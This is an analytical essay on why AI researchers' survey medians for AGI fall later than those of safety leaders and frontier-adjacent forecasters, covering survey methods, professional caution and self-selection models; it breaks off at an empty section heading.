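# Why AI researchers and frontier forecasters give different dates for AGI: selection and sampling biases in timeline surveys

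## Who was asked, when, and what they answered

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and forecasts of when it will arrive differ between groups. In December 2024, the combined forecast of 1,580 researchers who publish at leading AI venues gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety answered a similar question, and their median answer was 2033. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave an earlier date. The title of its November 2026 update places an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress that begins when AI takes over AI research, in 2027.

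"Earlier" and "later" are the safest words for such differences. "Optimistic" is ambiguous, since a person can expect AGI soon and dread it.

### What a timeline survey measures

The organisers of a timeline survey describe an event and ask respondents when it will happen. They usually ask for probabilities as well, because a single year would not show how sure a respondent is. The longest-running example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 in nearly the same form. Its main event is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them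 for it, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of them estimate the probability of HLMI by three future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

A person's median date is the year by which that person gives the event a 50% chance. For a group, the phrase can mean two things. One method lines up everybody's median dates and takes the one in the middle. ESPAI's authors worked differently in the 2022 and 2023 rounds: they fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. If F_i(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, and there are n respondents, the group's date is the t at which

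(F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n = 0.5.

The ESPAI headline date comes from an averaged curve, so it can differ from the date a typical researcher would give. Suppose three people give HLMI a 90%, 60% and 0% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 50%, so the group's date on the ESPAI method is 2040. But two of the three would put the chance at 50% by some earlier year, so the middle respondent's date is before 2040.

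This section also uses three terms from survey sampling. The sampling frame is the list from which the organisers draw the people they invite. If a town polls its residents from the landline directory, that directory is the frame, and the poll misses anyone who has only a mobile phone. Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who ignore the invitation. A hotel that emails a feedback form to every guest will hear from a disproportionate number of angry guests, though a higher response rate would reduce this bias. Self-selection happens before anyone draws up a list, when people enter a field, a job or a panel partly because of the belief that the survey later measures. Nearly every member of a running club will agree that running is fun, even if a pollster samples the club carefully and everyone responds.

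### The headline medians

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each ESPAI round. The four HLMI dates come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026), which covered the 2024 round after its results were published in September 2026, more than 18 months after the researchers answered. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 2059 and the later paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2060, a difference that does not matter here.

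The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). From 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal. That change probably does not explain why the forecast moved from 2059 to 2047, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones.

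The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey that puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, not for knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's dates for AGI. The head counts in the table, 205 experts and 52 superforecasters, come from the technology site AIMultiple and are best read as approximate. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 264 people from the two groups who had completed both this wave and the first one, slightly more than AIMultiple's total of 257.

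The record for forecasters is less uniform. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reported the figure for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* includes a panel recruited by the website AI Digest, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gives the dates when that survey was open. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the AI Futures update in its references. The 2027 in the update's title is a headline date rather than a median. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had earlier held a median date for AGI of around 2031, according to Epoch AI.

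In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers. The Romanian technology site Playtech reported their answers in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Group | People | How recruited | Month of survey | What they forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | Invited as recent authors at two conferences | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
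| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | Invited as recent authors at two conferences | June–August 2022 | HLMI | 2059 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | Invited as recent authors at six venues | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 | Invited as recent authors at six venues | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI Digest panel | 421 | Volunteers, mostly through X and a newsletter | November 2024–January 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
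| Leaders in AI safety | 59 | Attendees of a summit on existential risk who agreed to share their answers | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
| Metaculus users | Open crowd | Volunteers on a public website | Early 2026 | AGI by the website's own criteria † | About 2033 |
| LEAP experts | About 205 | Standing panel | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
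| LEAP superforecasters | About 52 | Standing panel, chosen for past accuracy | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Cybernews poll | 103 | Online poll of people with AI papers or preprints | October 2026 | AGI, loosely defined † | Three to five years away |
| AI Futures Project authors | A few | The organisation's own staff | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion † | 2027 (from the title) |

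† marks an event that could happen before AGI as defined above. Forecasts of an "automated coder", an AI that takes over programming, would also be marked.

### The pattern and its exceptions

Published researchers who answer ESPAI put AGI in the 2040s, while people who work on AI safety or follow AI progress closely enough to volunteer forecasts put it around 2030.

Part of the gap may exist because the surveys were run at different times. The ESPAI date moved five years earlier in the fourteen months between October 2023 and December 2024. The survey of safety leaders came another fourteen months after the 2024 round, and a second shift of the same size would have brought the researchers' date to 2037, four years from the safety leaders' date instead of nine. Nobody ran that survey, so 2037 is only an illustration. The AI Digest panel avoids this timing problem because its members answered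 in the same winter as ESPAI's respondents. They were asked about an event with the same definition, and half of them expected it by 2030, twelve years before the researchers' date.

The superforecasters' median date for AGI is 2047, later than those of the other small panels. They are a small panel of practised forecasters, which is also how people often describe the groups that give early dates. As a group, they have no ties to the leading AI companies. Small size and forecasting experience alone therefore cannot explain why the other small panels give earlier dates.

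The answers from LEAP's experts are harder to explain by a simple divide between insiders and outsiders. The panel includes industry leaders alongside AI scientists, policy researchers and economists. They answered more than a year after ESPAI's last round, by which time most forecasts had moved earlier, yet their median date is eight years later than that of ESPAI's respondents. It is also later than the dates given by all 59 safety leaders, which ranged from 2027 to 2045.

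The true gap may be wider than the table suggests, because the 2050 date applies only if AGI comes before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. An overall chance of 50% therefore requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional forecasts are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts 62.5% at about 2057. This figure is rough because it treats the medians of separate questions as one person's answers, but the overall date is clearly later than 2050. LEAP's definition, however, leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, and that should make the date earlier. But it also requires a commercial product costing no more than five times as much as human labour, and the respondents forecast the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a product exists.

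The Cybernews poll, taken in late 2026, is also an exception to the pattern, because its respondents had published or contributed to AI papers but gave early dates. Of these respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, so the cumulative share passes one half between 2029 and 2031. The poll shouldn't be given much weight, because it was small and used an undemanding definition of AGI, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

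Sarma and colleagues warn that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, since questions on a public website must eventually be settled, and narrower targets are easier to hit. Wording can shift the researchers' dates much more. In the 2024 ESPAI round, the date for HLMI was 2042, while the date for full automation of labour, in which machines could carry out every occupation, was 2098.

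Medians also hide disagreement within a group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. In the 2023 ESPAI round, the averaged curve reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Many published researchers must have given dates that would be ordinary among the safety leaders.

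### Who counts as academic, industrial or frontier-adjacent

People often describe the contrast as one between academics and insiders, and neither word fits well.

ESPAI's sampling frame is a list of authors who published at one of the chosen venues in the right year. It includes professors, doctoral students and company researchers, so the label "academic" describes where these people publish and gives little information about who employs them. According to Portfolio, the ESPAI team thinks the list probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, the part of industry that matters most here, because those companies have published less and less at these venues. The label "industrial" is just as broad, since it covers both people who build forecasting software for retailers and people who train the largest models.

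A more useful, narrower label is "frontier-adjacent forecaster", meaning someone who forecasts AI progress and works at, recently left, or works closely with a leading AI company or a group that evaluates its models. The AI Futures Project fits because its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024. Many of the 59 safety leaders probably fit too, at least loosely. The heads of the AI companies are a separate case because they make public predictions and do not sit on a panel. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some of them expected AGI within one to four years. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of LEAP forecasts predict much slower progress than that.

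The AI Digest panel included well-known forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, but 27% of its members reported no professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of the rest had five years or less. Epoch AI described them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Most of them are very unlikely to have had access to unreleased models, yet their dates were as early as those of people who might have had it. Metaculus users need no connection to AI. An early date is therefore not a reliable sign that the forecaster has non-public information.

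The gap has four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Researchers may give later dates out of professional caution, if a scientist risks more by predicting AGI too soon than too late. Self-selection may make the other groups' dates earlier, if people who already expect AGI soon are the ones who take up frontier work, AI safety or forecasting. People near the frontier who see new models and internal results before publication may also have good reason to expect faster progress. Finally, the groups may have given dates for different events, which could account for much of the gap even if their beliefs don't differ.

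## The case that professional caution makes researchers' dates later

Suppose a researcher privately gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years, but gives a survey 21 years for the same odds. If many researchers do the same, the group's date will be later than its members expect. Scientists have at least three habits that could produce this result: they protect their reputations, they avoid claims that nobody has demonstrated, and they stay close to what their colleagues seem to believe. These habits often go together, but they don't all push dates in the same direction.

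### Reputation, evidence and conformity

AI researchers have historical reasons to worry about their reputations. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a harsh review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and British funding for the field fell sharply. A second slump came in the late 1980s, after companies lost faith in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. People in the field call these slumps "AI winters". A researcher who lived through one, or trained under someone who did, had good reason to think that a laboratory could lose its grants by promising human-level AI, whereas few researchers, if any, seem to have lost grants by predicting it too late.

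This worry persisted in 2022. That May and June, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Of the 327 respondents who had recently published at the field's main venues, 30% expected NLP funding and jobs to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62% expected this within thirty.

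Still, the famous failures make ordinary researchers seem rasher than they were. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) mentions a poll that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, took at a London lecture series in 1972. Most respondents thought something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away. Michie took the poll before Lighthill's review came out, so late dates cannot be only a reaction to the AI winters.

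The habit of claiming only what someone has shown can also make dates later, even among researchers who don't fear embarrassment. Scientists learn to keep their conclusions within their evidence, and reviewers cut claims that go further. That rule works well for journal articles but poorly for forecasts, because a forecaster has to put a probability on something nobody has seen yet. A researcher who goes from "nobody has shown that this method leads to AGI" to "this method probably won't lead to AGI" has mistaken a lack of proof for a reason to expect failure, and gives a later date as a result.

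Conformity is the weakest of the three habits as an explanation for late dates. Say that each person reports a weighted average of two dates, their own and the one they take to be normal in the field. If x is the average of people's own dates, m is the date they think is normal, and w is the weight they give it, the average report is

(1 − w)x + wm.

If researchers judge their colleagues' views correctly, conformity pulls individual answers closer together but doesn't move the average. It makes the group's date later only if researchers think their colleagues expect AGI later than they really do. That could happen after the release of a surprising new model, if each researcher moves their own date earlier and assumes that nobody else has.

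### How an uneven penalty moves a date

The effect of reputation is easier to see with some algebra. Let T be the number of years until AGI, which the researcher doesn't know, and r the number that the researcher reports. If the report turns out too early, each year of error costs a. If it turns out too late, each year costs b. The expected cost of reporting r is

C(r) = a × E[max(T − r, 0)] + b × E[max(r − T, 0)],

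where E is the average over the researcher's own beliefs about T.

Now consider moving the report slightly later. Let F(r) be the probability the researcher gives to AGI arriving within r years. With probability 1 − F(r), AGI comes after r, and the later report saves a for each year of the move. With probability F(r), AGI comes before r, and the later report costs b for each year. The researcher gains by moving the date until the two balance:

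b × F(r) = a × (1 − F(r)), so F(r) = a / (a + b).

The best report is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of the researcher's beliefs. When a and b are equal, this is the median, so a researcher who minds both kinds of error equally has no reason to report an earlier or later date.

Suppose a researcher's private median is 15 years and the distribution is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that logarithm (the log-spread) is 0.8, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 7 and 33 years. If each year too early carries twice the penalty of each year too late (a = 2b), the best report is the two-thirds quantile. This is 0.43 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve, so the researcher reports 15 × e^(0.8 × 0.43), or about 21 years. If the penalties are reversed (b = 2a), the exponent becomes negative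 and the report is about 11 years.

| Relative costs | Quantile to report | Years reported, log-spread 0.4 | Years reported, log-spread 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 4a | 1/5 | 11 | 8 |
| b = 2a | 1/3 | 13 | 11 |
| a = b | 1/2 | 15 | 15 |
| a = 2b | 2/3 | 18 | 21 |
| a = 4b | 4/5 | 21 | 29 |

Caution delays a researcher's date more when the researcher is less certain of it. Someone who is fairly sure of the date has little room to give a later one, but hardly anyone is fairly sure when AGI will arrive.

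The bottom rows, where predicting too late a date matters less, might suit a scientist who fears looking like a crank. The top rows might suit someone who works on AI safety or emergency planning and thinks the worst outcome is for AGI to arrive before anybody has prepared. If one person considered a date that was too late twice as bad as one that was too early, and another considered it half as bad, they would report dates ten years apart even if their beliefs were identical. So this argument gives no reason to treat the forecasters' earlier dates as the candid ones.

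In the winter of 2024–25, the AI Digest panel put HLMI about 5 years away, and ESPAI's respondents put it about 17 years away. Suppose both groups had the same beliefs, with a log-spread of 0.8, and the panel reported its true median. For caution to explain the gap, the researchers would have to treat naming a date a year too early as about 15 times as bad as naming one a year too late, which is hard to believe. If the researchers shaded their dates later and the panel shaded its dates earlier, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 in each group would be enough, and their shared median would be about nine years. The ratios would be lower if the groups' beliefs were more uncertain. Even so, the researchers' caution probably accounts for only part of the gap.

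The algebra best fits a person who has to name one date and will later be judged on it. ESPAI's question about the 50% point asks for the median, so a respondent who gives the two-thirds quantile has answered the wrong question, perhaps without noticing.

### Reticence in climate science and economics

Climate scientists have argued about professional caution for longer than AI researchers have. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalled a court case in which a lawyer for car manufacturers told him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. He couldn't name one on the spot, although the relevant scientists had seemed deeply worried about the ice sheets in conversations and emails.

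Hansen suspected that scientists were rewarded for caution, which he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer had warned that global warming could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, and he thought that those who preached caution did better at getting research money. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his own group after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels.

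Hansen also suggested that the fear would be lopsided because scientists feel the danger of "crying wolf" now, while the danger of "fiddling while Rome burns" seems further off. In the terms used above, a is larger than b because the penalty for an early date comes sooner. The same could easily be true in AI. A researcher who predicts AGI within five years may look foolish in five years, whereas one who says forty will look wrong that soon only if AGI comes early, and many others will then have been wrong too. However, Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed.

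Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), looked for a pattern in studies that compared the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC's first report had predicted more warming than followed, but underestimates were more common. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

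Their reasoning about the cause also applies to AI. A general fear of being wrong, or a wish to stay near the community's average, should produce errors in both directions. For the errors to fall mostly in one direction, scientists must mind over-predicting more than under-predicting, which means a is larger than b.

Brysse and colleagues gave an example of how such a preference could form. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. An editorial in the *Washington Times* accused people at the agency of wanting to create a panic, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an ozone hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to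 the holes over Antarctica in some years.

The closest thing to direct testimony comes from Brysse and colleagues' interview with Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole. He told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports. If he was right, the published forecasts were milder than what their authors believed. But IPCC authors have to agree on a text, and Brysse and colleagues suspected that the tendency to understate is stronger in such groups than in scientists working alone. ESPAI's respondents answer separately, so the effect may be weaker among them.

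Other climate scientists don't accept the argument. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence for it "weak tea". He thought the examples showed a preference for quantities scientists can calculate over those they can only describe. He also pointed out that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions, including some who wrongly forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. He complained that the idea is hard to debunk, because a reticent scientist won't admit to being reticent. Claims that AI researchers are reticent are hard to debunk for the same reason. Yet the preference Schmidt describes is close to the habit of claiming only what one has shown, which can make a forecast too mild even when the forecaster isn't afraid of seeming dramatic.

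Research on economic forecasters suggests that people whose careers depend on their predictions can have a reason to depart from the consensus. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on the publicity their employers get from correct forecasts. A correct forecast brings more publicity if few others made it, so forecasters with identical information have a reason to make different predictions. In twenty years of American growth forecasts, the forecasters whose employers had most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus.

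Ottaviani and Sørensen found a more mixed result in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). In a contest where only the winner gains, forecasters exaggerate their differences. If they want to look well informed, and the audience takes their forecasts at face value, they have an incentive to move those forecasts towards what everyone already expected. An audience that understands this incentive will allow for it, and the forecasts become vaguer but not biased.

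An academic who wants to seem sound is more like the forecaster who shades towards the consensus, while someone who builds a public following on AI predictions is more like the contestant, who moves away from it. Shading makes the academic's date later only if the consensus is later than the academic's own estimate. A contestant who expects AGI sooner than most people do will give a date even earlier than their own estimate, and one who expects it later will give an even later date.

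### What AI researchers think their colleagues believe

The survey by Michael and colleagues comes closest to testing conformity among AI researchers. Respondents gave their own view of each statement and then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree with it, which allows a direct comparison between researchers' own views and what they think their colleagues believe.

Of the respondents, 57% agreed that recent developments were significant steps towards AGI, and their predictions of the split were similar. There was therefore no hidden majority of people who each thought they were alone in taking AGI seriously.

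The NLP researchers surveyed badly misjudged their colleagues' views on scaling, the practice of making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. The survey asked whether they agreed that existing techniques, given the resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, but only 17% did, the largest such error in the survey. Conformity would have pulled these researchers towards faith in scaling, and presumably towards earlier dates, but most of them still rejected the statement.

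Some of the other answers don't fit well with a reluctance to make dramatic claims. Most respondents (73%) agreed that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A smaller share (36%) found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war, and some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a milder wording.

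One result does suggest that researchers hold back in public. Of the respondents, 67% thought that most research in their field was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had predicted. Michael and colleagues suggested that people who hold this view may be less likely to voice it publicly. But they expressed it in a questionnaire, which is also how ESPAI collects its dates.

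This evidence is limited because the 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible, more of them heard about the survey through Twitter than through any other channel, and nobody asked them when they expected AGI.

If caution is a habit of academic life, academics should give later dates than people in business. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 for dates. Their analysis of 157 respondents compared students, academics, researchers, engineers and executives with company founders, controlling for region, gender and conference. Being an academic had no statistically significant effect in any of five scenarios. In the two most demanding scenarios, where AI could do 99% of the tasks that people are paid for, academics' dates were very slightly earlier than founders'. In the least demanding, where AI could do half of those tasks, academics' estimated wait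 was about 60% longer, but with so few respondents this could well be chance. The conference people attended mattered more than their job.

This is a weak test, because company researchers who publish go through the same peer review as academics, and a habit that everybody in the sample shares would not show up as a difference between jobs. An earlier survey by Toby Walsh, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, did include outsiders. The median dates for HLMI were 2065 among AI researchers, 2061 among robotics experts and 2039 among people who had read an online article about a poker-playing program. Professional caution would explain this difference, but so would the experts' better knowledge of the obstacles.

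The ESPAI dates rule out one simple form of caution, which is always placing AGI the same number of years away. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever someone asks, although the evidence for it comes from a limited set of predictions. That range would suit a cautious person because it is close enough to make the subject important but too far off to allow an early test of the forecast. But ESPAI respondents put AGI 45 years away in the 2016 round and about 18 in the 2024 round. This trend could still be consistent with researchers adding, say, 40% to their private estimates of the time remaining, because the reported figures would shrink along with the private ones.

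### Confidential answers and real disagreement

The main problem with the reputational argument is that survey answers are confidential. Colleagues and funders never find out who gave which date, so an early answer can't hurt the respondent's reputation. Hansen's own evidence supports this objection. In the late 1980s, after he had told the US Congress that human-made warming was under way, scientists at a conference told the journalist Richard Kerr that most of those present would probably agree in a "secret ballot". By Hansen's account, they were reluctant to say so themselves. A confidential survey is much like a secret ballot, so this kind of reticence should affect ESPAI much less than it affects public statements, which the next section compares with surveys.

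Professional caution can make the survey dates later only if it has become a habit of thought. This is plausible, since a person who has hedged every claim for twenty years may not stop when answering a questionnaire. But a habit that deep changes what people believe, so a researcher who answers 2042 believes that date and isn't hiding an earlier one. The belief may still be mistaken, but scoring forecasts against outcomes is a better way to find out than guessing at motives.

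Many researchers also have technical reasons for their dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, two-thirds had a mainly academic affiliation and 19% were in corporate research. About a fifth were students. According to TechSpot, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI.

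A merely cautious person would have avoided that answer, because someone who refuses to go beyond the evidence has no more basis for "very unlikely" than for "likely". These respondents took a position that future models could prove wrong. In 2022, before most of the recent progress, NLP researchers had leaned the same way on a related question. It seems many researchers simply think AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet.

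The AAAI result doesn't give a date, however. Someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect the missing ideas within fifteen years, which would be consistent with ESPAI's 2042. The respondents also answered before the models of late 2025 and 2026 came out, and some have probably changed their minds since.

Norms also can't explain disagreement among people who share them. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

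None of the surveys discussed here directly measured caution in AI timeline answers. An organiser could do so by telling a random half of the respondents that their names will appear beside their dates. If that half gave later dates than the other half, the difference would show how much people adjust their answers in public. It would not capture caution that respondents also exercise in private, which is the only kind that could have affected the ESPAI dates. The organiser could also get a rough value for a/b by asking respondents how much worse it would be to predict AGI ten years too early than ten years too late.

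## The case that early expectations draw people into forecasting and frontier work

Unlike caution, which affects what people tell a survey, self-selection affects who belongs to each group. It could therefore lead two groups to give different dates even if everyone answered honestly.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the usual source for this argument, starts from the idea that people's timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general hopefulness and their reading of the history of technology. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, since few want to spend a career on a problem where they expect little progress. Among AI researchers, those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. AI researchers would then give earlier dates than equally knowledgeable outsiders,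 and AGI researchers would give earlier dates still.

If AI Impacts is right, a thousand adults picked by lottery and trained in AI for ten years would give later dates for AGI than the people who chose to work in the field, even though both groups would know the same things.

If some people expect AGI sooner than others only because they have read more, a group that attracts them attracts better-informed people, and its early dates deserve more weight. Selection misleads only to the extent that the early expectations came from temperament or accident. AI Impacts also limits the argument to forecasts that rest on personal judgement rather than on explicit procedures that others can check for bias. But explicit procedures can still depend on personal judgement. Sarma and colleagues note that models which forecast AGI from trends in computing power are highly sensitive to their inputs, and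 somebody has to choose those inputs.

A group that expects AGI early biases a set of predictions only when it makes a disproportionate share of them. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% went to AI or AGI researchers.

### A model of who joins

Suppose everyone in a large population has a median date for AGI, and the middle person's date is 25 years away. The number of years until each person's date follows a lognormal distribution with a log-spread of 0.8. (Here the log-spread measures how much people disagree with each other, not one researcher's uncertainty as in the previous section.) The third of people with the earliest dates join a forecasting panel at four times the rate of everyone else, and joining doesn't change anyone's date.

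Suppose 4% of the earliest third join the panel, and 1% of everyone else. Out of every 300 people, the panel then gets four members from the earliest third and two from the rest. Half of the panel is three people, or three-quarters of the early members, so the panel's median falls three-quarters of the way through the earliest third. That is the population's 25th percentile, which is 25 × e^(−0.8 × 0.67), or about 15 years. The panel's median is ten years earlier than the population's, even though its members have no new information.

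More generally, if the earliest share s of the population joins at k times the rate of the rest, the panel's median sits at the population quantile

q = (ks + 1 − s) / 2k,

as long as q is no larger than s. With s fixed at one third, the results are as follows.

| Joining rate of the earliest third | Population percentile at the panel's median | Panel's median in years, log-spread 0.4 | Panel's median in years, log-spread 0.8 |
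|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rest | 50th | 25 | 25 |
| Twice the rest | 33rd | 21 | 18 |
| Four times the rest | 25th | 19 | 15 |
| Ten times the rest | 20th | 18 | 13 |
| Nobody else joins | 17th | 17 | 12 |

A mild preference accounts for most of the shift in the median. At the wider spread, doubling the joining rate of people who expect AGI early moves the median seven years earlier, while going from ten times the rate to excluding everyone else moves it only about one more year.

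With joining rates of 4% and 1%, the median date among people who stay outside the field moves only about three months later. AI Impacts similarly argues that, because the real field is much smaller than the population it recruits from, most of the distortion should be in the field's dates rather than the outsiders'.

The argument has two stages of entry, first into AI research and then into AGI work, so the model can be run twice. In the second run, the panel represents AI researchers, whose median forecast is 15 years. If the third who expect AGI soonest take up AGI work at four times the rate of their colleagues, the median among AGI researchers is the 25th percentile among AI researchers, or about 10 years. The median forecasts would then be 25 years for outsiders, 15 for AI researchers and 10 for AGI researchers, even if no group knew more than the others.

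Selection alone could explain the gap between the forecasts from the winter of 2024–25, but only if it was strong. ESPAI's respondents put HLMI about 17 years away, while the AI Digest panel put it about 5 years away. If researchers' dates have a log-spread of 0.8, a panel drawn only from the earliest third would still have a median of about 8 years. To reach 5, the panel would have to exclude everyone but the earliest eighth. If researchers disagree much more, with a log-spread of 1.5, an eightfold difference in joining rates would be enough.

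### What the MIRI dataset contains

A collection of public predictions first prompted the argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, paid two people to gather it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version. The editors cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. They then read each statement as a claim about the year from which human-level AI was more likely than not. For example, they coded "AI will arrive in about 2045" as 2045.

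The predictions made since 2000 divide like this.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The two groups of researchers gave dates 18 years apart, a gap usually quoted as "two decades." Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, adds that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher, so a few extreme answers did not create the gap.

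The groups are very small, though, and the sorting was rough. A colleague of Grace's sorted people using his knowledge of the fields and some online searching. He didn't think he had looked at the predicted dates first, but he probably already knew some of them. The predictions were also made over a span of at least twelve years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier. Some of the recorded years are later than the person's real median, because someone who expects AI by 2020 will also agree, if asked, that it will exist by 2060.

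Even if the 18-year difference is real, selection may not have caused it. AI Impacts warns that "it is hard to exclude expertise as an explanation", and treats the gaps between groups as upper limits on the bias. These are roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

Grace considered three reasons why AGI researchers might give earlier dates than other AI researchers. They might underestimate how long their own project will take, as people do with most projects. They might be close enough to the work to see something that others haven't heard about yet (discussed in the next section). Or the subfield might attract people who already expected AGI early, and she found it hard to imagine that this played no part. She also tried to tell these causes apart by how the answers were distributed. Overconfidence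 might halve every estimate of the time remaining. Selection should make AGI researchers' dates resemble the earliest dates from other AI researchers. Expertise might narrow the range of dates or rule some out. But these patterns would look fairly similar on a graph, and all of them roughly fitted the data.

A larger sample has the same problem. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues had 45 completed responses from a conference on human-level AI, which included the annual AGI conference, and 119 from two general AI conferences. Everyone answered the same questions in the same summer, which avoids the worst faults of the MIRI dataset. Other things being equal, people at the human-level AI conference expected to wait about 54% less time than the others for the hardest scenario, a single system that could do 99% of paid tasks. They expected to wait about 31% less time for AI that could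 do half of paid tasks, though that difference could be due to chance.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that the same attendees were less uncertain, measuring uncertainty as the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates. For the hardest scenario, that range was about 53% shorter, almost exactly the same reduction as in the median wait. Halving the wait until every date would also halve the range, so the attendees were no more certain relative to the wait. The shorter range is therefore not itself evidence of expertise. The survey confirms that people who attend events about AGI give earlier dates than other researchers, but it doesn't show why.

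### Are AI researchers early compared with outsiders?

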